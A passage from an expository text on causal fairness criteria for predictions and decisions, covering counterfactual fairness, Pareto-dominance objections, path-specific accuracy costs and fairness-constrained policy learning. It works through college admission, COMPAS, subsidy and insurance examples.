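### A fair score and an unchanged risk

In the earlier university example, discrimination directly affects students' later success, so Y = U + A. If the groups are of equal size, the most accurate counterfactually fair prediction is U + 0.5. Two students with U = 1 therefore both receive a prediction of 1.5, although the expected value of Y is 1 for the student in group 0 and 2 for the student in group 1.

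Silva considers this criticism of counterfactual fairness better motivated than the technical ones, and gives two cases. In the first, a university might admit a candidate from a disadvantaged group because of a fair score, but the obstacles that held back the candidate's earlier grades continue during the degree. The candidate might have done better on a less demanding course. In the second, a business owner applies for a loan in a community prejudiced against the owner's ethnic group. That prejudice doesn't lower the fair score, but it can still ruin the business and leave the owner in debt.

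Silva replies that an applicant with a higher chance of failing may still succeed. A lender could use an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases, then rank everyone else by the fair score. He also asks why the applicant should bear most of the consequences of failure. Governments or charities could cover part of the loss on loans to higher-risk applicants, tax incentives could encourage banks to make these loans, and universities could help struggling students transfer quickly to a more suitable course.

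The second part of the reply is stronger. How much a failed loan harms the borrower depends on the terms of the loan, which an institution can change. But somebody has to pay for that protection, and a fairness criterion can't require anyone to do so. The screening step also brings back some of the effect of A. If the university rejected everyone with an expected success below 0.5, a student with U = 0.2 would fail the screen in group 0 but pass it in group 1. The whole procedure would violate counterfactual fairness, even though the score used in its second step satisfies it.

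### Policies that every stakeholder would reject

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) raise a broader objection. They study decisions rather than predictions, and their example is a college that can admit only a fixed share of its applicants. They consider five criteria, three about how admission affects graduation and two about how race affects admission.

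| Criterion | What it requires of the college | Does another policy beat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual predictive parity | Among rejected applicants, the same share of each group would have graduated if admitted | In some common cases |
| Counterfactual equalized odds | Equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and among those who would not | Almost always |
| Conditional principal fairness | Equal admission rates among applicants with the same chosen features and the same outcomes with and without admission | Almost always |
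| Counterfactual fairness | Among applicants with the same record, changing race would not change the admission rate | Almost always |
| Path-specific fairness | The same, but changing race only along chosen routes | Almost always |

The last column refers to strong Pareto dominance, which means that some other policy within the same budget is better in the eyes of every stakeholder. In the main example, a stakeholder values each admitted student at

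(chance of graduating if admitted) + λ × (1 if the student belongs to the target group, otherwise 0).

The target group might be one underrepresented in higher education. Stakeholders can disagree about λ, the weight on diversity, but nobody's λ is negative. The general theorem covers any stakeholders who agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group.

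For such stakeholders, a policy that isn't dominated must set one cut-off for each group and admit the applicants above it. With two groups, the budget and one fairness condition are enough to determine both cut-offs. Counterfactual equalized odds imposes two conditions, one for applicants who would graduate and one for those who would not, so the second can hold only by coincidence and would fail if the applicant pool changed slightly. "Almost always" therefore means for all but a negligible set of possible applicant populations. The theorem doesn't establish how much better the alternative policy is.

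A simulation shows that the loss can be large. It has 100,000 applicants, a third of them in the target group, and a college that admits half of all applicants. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and test scores. The equations imply average scores of 51 in the target group and 60 in the other group. The college sees only each applicant's race and test score.

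Counterfactual fairness then requires the college to admit applicants by lottery. Under the criterion, the highest chance of admission any applicant has must equal the average chance across all the records that applicant might have had in the other group. No record has a better chance, so the average can be that high only if all those records have the same chance. In the simulation, any test score is possible after a change of race, so everyone must have the same chance. If the file also contained age, and race didn't affect age, the college could select by age but still not by test score.

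The lottery would admit about 16,700 students from the target group, and the published equations imply that about 30,800 of the 50,000 admitted students would graduate. Admitting the higher-scoring half of each group would admit just as many target-group students and produce more graduates. The college could then move a few places to the target group and have both more target-group students and more graduates than under the lottery.

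### Replies to the theorem

"Every stakeholder" covers fewer people than it seems to. An applicant with a low test score would prefer the lottery, but doesn't rank applicants as the theorem requires. The theorem also excludes anyone who cares about how the college decides as well as whom it admits. For example, someone who thinks race should never affect an admission decision could accept a policy that produces fewer graduates. Tang and colleagues classify the analysis as utilitarian and note two standard objections to utilitarianism that apply here: it adds up benefits regardless of how they are distributed, and it disregards how an outcome came about.

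Another reply is that counterfactual fairness was meant for predictions. Silva points out that a model can predict each applicant's grades separately, but when places are limited, one applicant's admission depends on the others. A college could start from fair predictions and then add other aims, such as a minimum intake from some background. The theorem applies to that college only if the final decisions must also satisfy the criterion.

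Even with this distinction, a counterfactually fair score computed from race and test result in the simulation would also have to be the same for everyone, since any applicant might have had any other result. The averages that FairLearning produces can differ between applicants only because, as the exam example showed, they need not be exactly counterfactually fair.

The theorem's conclusion can fail when a person's record determines what it would have been in the other group. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that if race shifted every test score by the same amount, the college could satisfy the criterion with cut-offs that differ by that amount. Suppose X = A + U, the target group is group 0, and the chance of graduating depends only on X and rises with it. The college admits applicants in group 0 who score at least t and applicants in group 1 who score at least t + 1. A stakeholder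 whose λ equals the difference in graduation chances between those two scores would consider this policy the best possible, so no alternative could be better for every stakeholder.

Their theorem about counterfactual fairness excludes models in which a person's counterfactual record differs from the actual one by a constant shift, because it assumes that the actual record leaves the counterfactual one uncertain. They think a constant shift would be rare in practice, which is plausible. But many methods for building fair predictors assume one, and a builder who relies on that assumption can't consistently dismiss it as unrealistic when applying the theorem.

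Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the constraints and choose the policy with the best expected results, counting diversity as one of the benefits. The college would still need causal reasoning to estimate what admission does for each applicant, and would have to decide how much weight to give diversity. In *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020), Viviano and Bradic keep a fairness criterion but apply it after considering welfare. The planner first finds the policies for which no alternative would raise one group's welfare without lowering the other's, then picks the least unfair of them. Legally required fairness rules can still limit which policies the planner considers.

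### What each causal route costs in accuracy

In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024), Plecko and Bareinboim measure how much removing each causal route increases prediction error, which a total such as the 5% to 6% rise in the law-school experiment doesn't show. They train a predictor that removes the effects along some routes and keeps the effects along the others equal to those on the label. The path-specific excess loss is the increase in prediction error when one more route is removed.

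For example, let W = A + U and Y = A + W + U_Y, where the groups are the same size and the background variables have variance 1. The table gives the best linear predictors and their loss, measured as the increase in mean squared error.

| Routes removed | Prediction | Gap between groups | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A + W | 2 | 0 |
| Direct | W + 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Indirect | A + 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
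| Both | 1 for everyone | 0 | 2 |

The cost of a route depends on the order of removal. Removing the direct effect costs 0.25 if it goes first, but 0.75 if it goes second. Plecko and Bareinboim average over all the orders, a rule known in game theory as the Shapley value. Here that gives 0.5 for the direct route and 1.5 for the indirect one, which add up to the total of 2. (The formula for their own linear example has half the correct value for one term.)

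Counterfactual fairness would produce only half as much excess loss in this case. It allows the predictor W − A + 1, whose excess loss is 1, because it lets the effects of the two routes cancel, as they did earlier in W − A. The other half comes from requiring each route to have no effect on its own.

On the COMPAS data, Plecko and Bareinboim measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender.

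| Effect of race removed | Average loss of AUROC | Average reduction in the gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | about 12 points | 5 points |
| Spurious | 6 points | 3 points |
| Direct | Negligible | None |

Removing the indirect effect lowered accuracy by 9 to 15 points, depending on the order in which the effects were removed. Removing the spurious effect reduced the gap slightly more for each point of accuracy lost. In the story that frames the analysis, a team therefore proposes a predictor that removes the direct and spurious effects but keeps the indirect effect.

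These figures could help a court decide whether a less discriminatory model would work almost as well. But they measure accuracy against recorded reoffending. If police record more of one group's offences, part of the lost accuracy comes from the model no longer reproducing that bias. Tang and colleagues argue more generally that pushing a prediction towards a discriminatory label isn't desirable, even with a fairness constraint.

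### Changing the outcomes themselves

Tang and colleagues describe identifying unfair causal paths and keeping them out of a prediction as working *against* the data-generating process. Working *with* the process means accepting that a lender controls its model but not the causes of default, and studying how today's decisions affect the people and data that later decisions will depend on. For instance, if one group faces higher hurdles in both lending and admissions, public investment in education may help more than correcting each model separately.

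Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, take a step in this direction. Instead of adjusting a prediction, they choose who should receive a limited resource, in order to improve real outcomes. One of their examples is a subsidy for moving to a neighbourhood with good transport. A person's income over the next ten years, in thousands of dollars, is

Y = X + 100Z + 50Z × A + U,

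where X is professional qualifications, Z is 1 for someone who receives the subsidy, and A is 1 for the majority group. The subsidy is worth 150 to a member of the majority and 100 to a member of the minority, who faces discrimination. With money for one subsidy, a planner who maximises total income gives it to the majority applicant. (The paper says a large enough advantage in qualifications would change this, but in its equation qualifications add the same amount with or without the subsidy.)

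To prevent this, Kusner and colleagues limit how much anyone may gain from belonging to their group. Under a plan z, the expected outcome with a person's actual group may exceed the expected outcome with another group by less than τ:

E[Y(a, z)] − E[Y(a′, z)] < τ.

The majority applicant would gain 50 from group membership, so a limit of 40 sends the subsidy to the minority applicant. Total income is then 50 lower than it could have been. The limit can't help when an intervention benefits both groups equally, because no way of handing it out would narrow the gap. A better algorithm wouldn't solve this, so the planner would need a different intervention.

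One study considered a hypothetical government program that would pay for a calculus teacher at 25 of 345 New York City high schools, to raise the share of students who take college entrance exams. The model let students benefit from classes at nearby schools and treated each school's majority race as its protected attribute. The plan gave all 25 teachers to majority-white schools when no causal limit was imposed, but to majority-Black and majority-Hispanic schools when the limit was tight.

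This criterion concerns what happens to people after a decision, which an audit of Ŷ cannot assess. The New York result still depends on a model fitted to existing records. If majority-white schools with calculus classes have other advantages that the model omits, the model will overstate what a new teacher would achieve there. A trial that assigned teachers at random could check for this error. Kusner and colleagues defined the limit using only features that A does not affect, so that experiments could in principle estimate it.

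### Equal decisions with unequal outcomes

Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask in *Double Fairness Policy Learning* when an institution can make both its decisions and their outcomes fair. They first compare people from different groups who have the same record. In this comparison, both kinds of fairness are possible at once only if, for every record, neither group does better than the other under both available decisions.

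The subsidy example only just meets this condition. Equally qualified people from the two groups expect the same income without a subsidy, but the majority applicant expects 50 more with one. If everyone has the same chance p of a subsidy, the expected gap is 50p, which is zero only if nobody gets one. If the chances can differ, the planner could equalize expected outcomes by giving every minority applicant a subsidy and each majority applicant a two-thirds chance of one, so that both groups gain 100 on average.

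When perfect fairness of both kinds is impossible, Bian and colleagues look for policies where one kind of unfairness can't be reduced without increasing the other, then pick the most valuable of these. They tested this on 18,276 Belgian motor insurance records, with gender as the protected attribute. The decision was whether to class a customer as high risk, and the outcome was the customer's benefit. They measured unfairness as the average squared change when a customer's gender and the features it affects change.

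| Policy | Value to the insurer | Unfairness of decisions | Unfairness of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value, no fairness aim | −9.38 | 0.38 | 1.10 |
| Fair decisions only | −10.40 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Fair outcomes only | −10.23 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Both | −10.18 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The second policy passes a test of its decisions perfectly but leaves a sizeable difference in outcomes. The records contained no premiums, so Bian and colleagues generated and adjusted them for gender. The table therefore shows that fair decisions can coexist with unequal outcomes, but it isn't evidence about how Belgian insurers treat women.

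Their other dataset covers 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship course. Admitting everyone led to the most start-up work, and this policy treats men and women identically. Bian and colleagues then limited the course to 179 places, the number in the original data. The best policy under that limit had a decision unfairness of 0.69. Their method cut this to 0.09, while the expected share of applicants who went on to work in start-ups fell from 23% to 22%.
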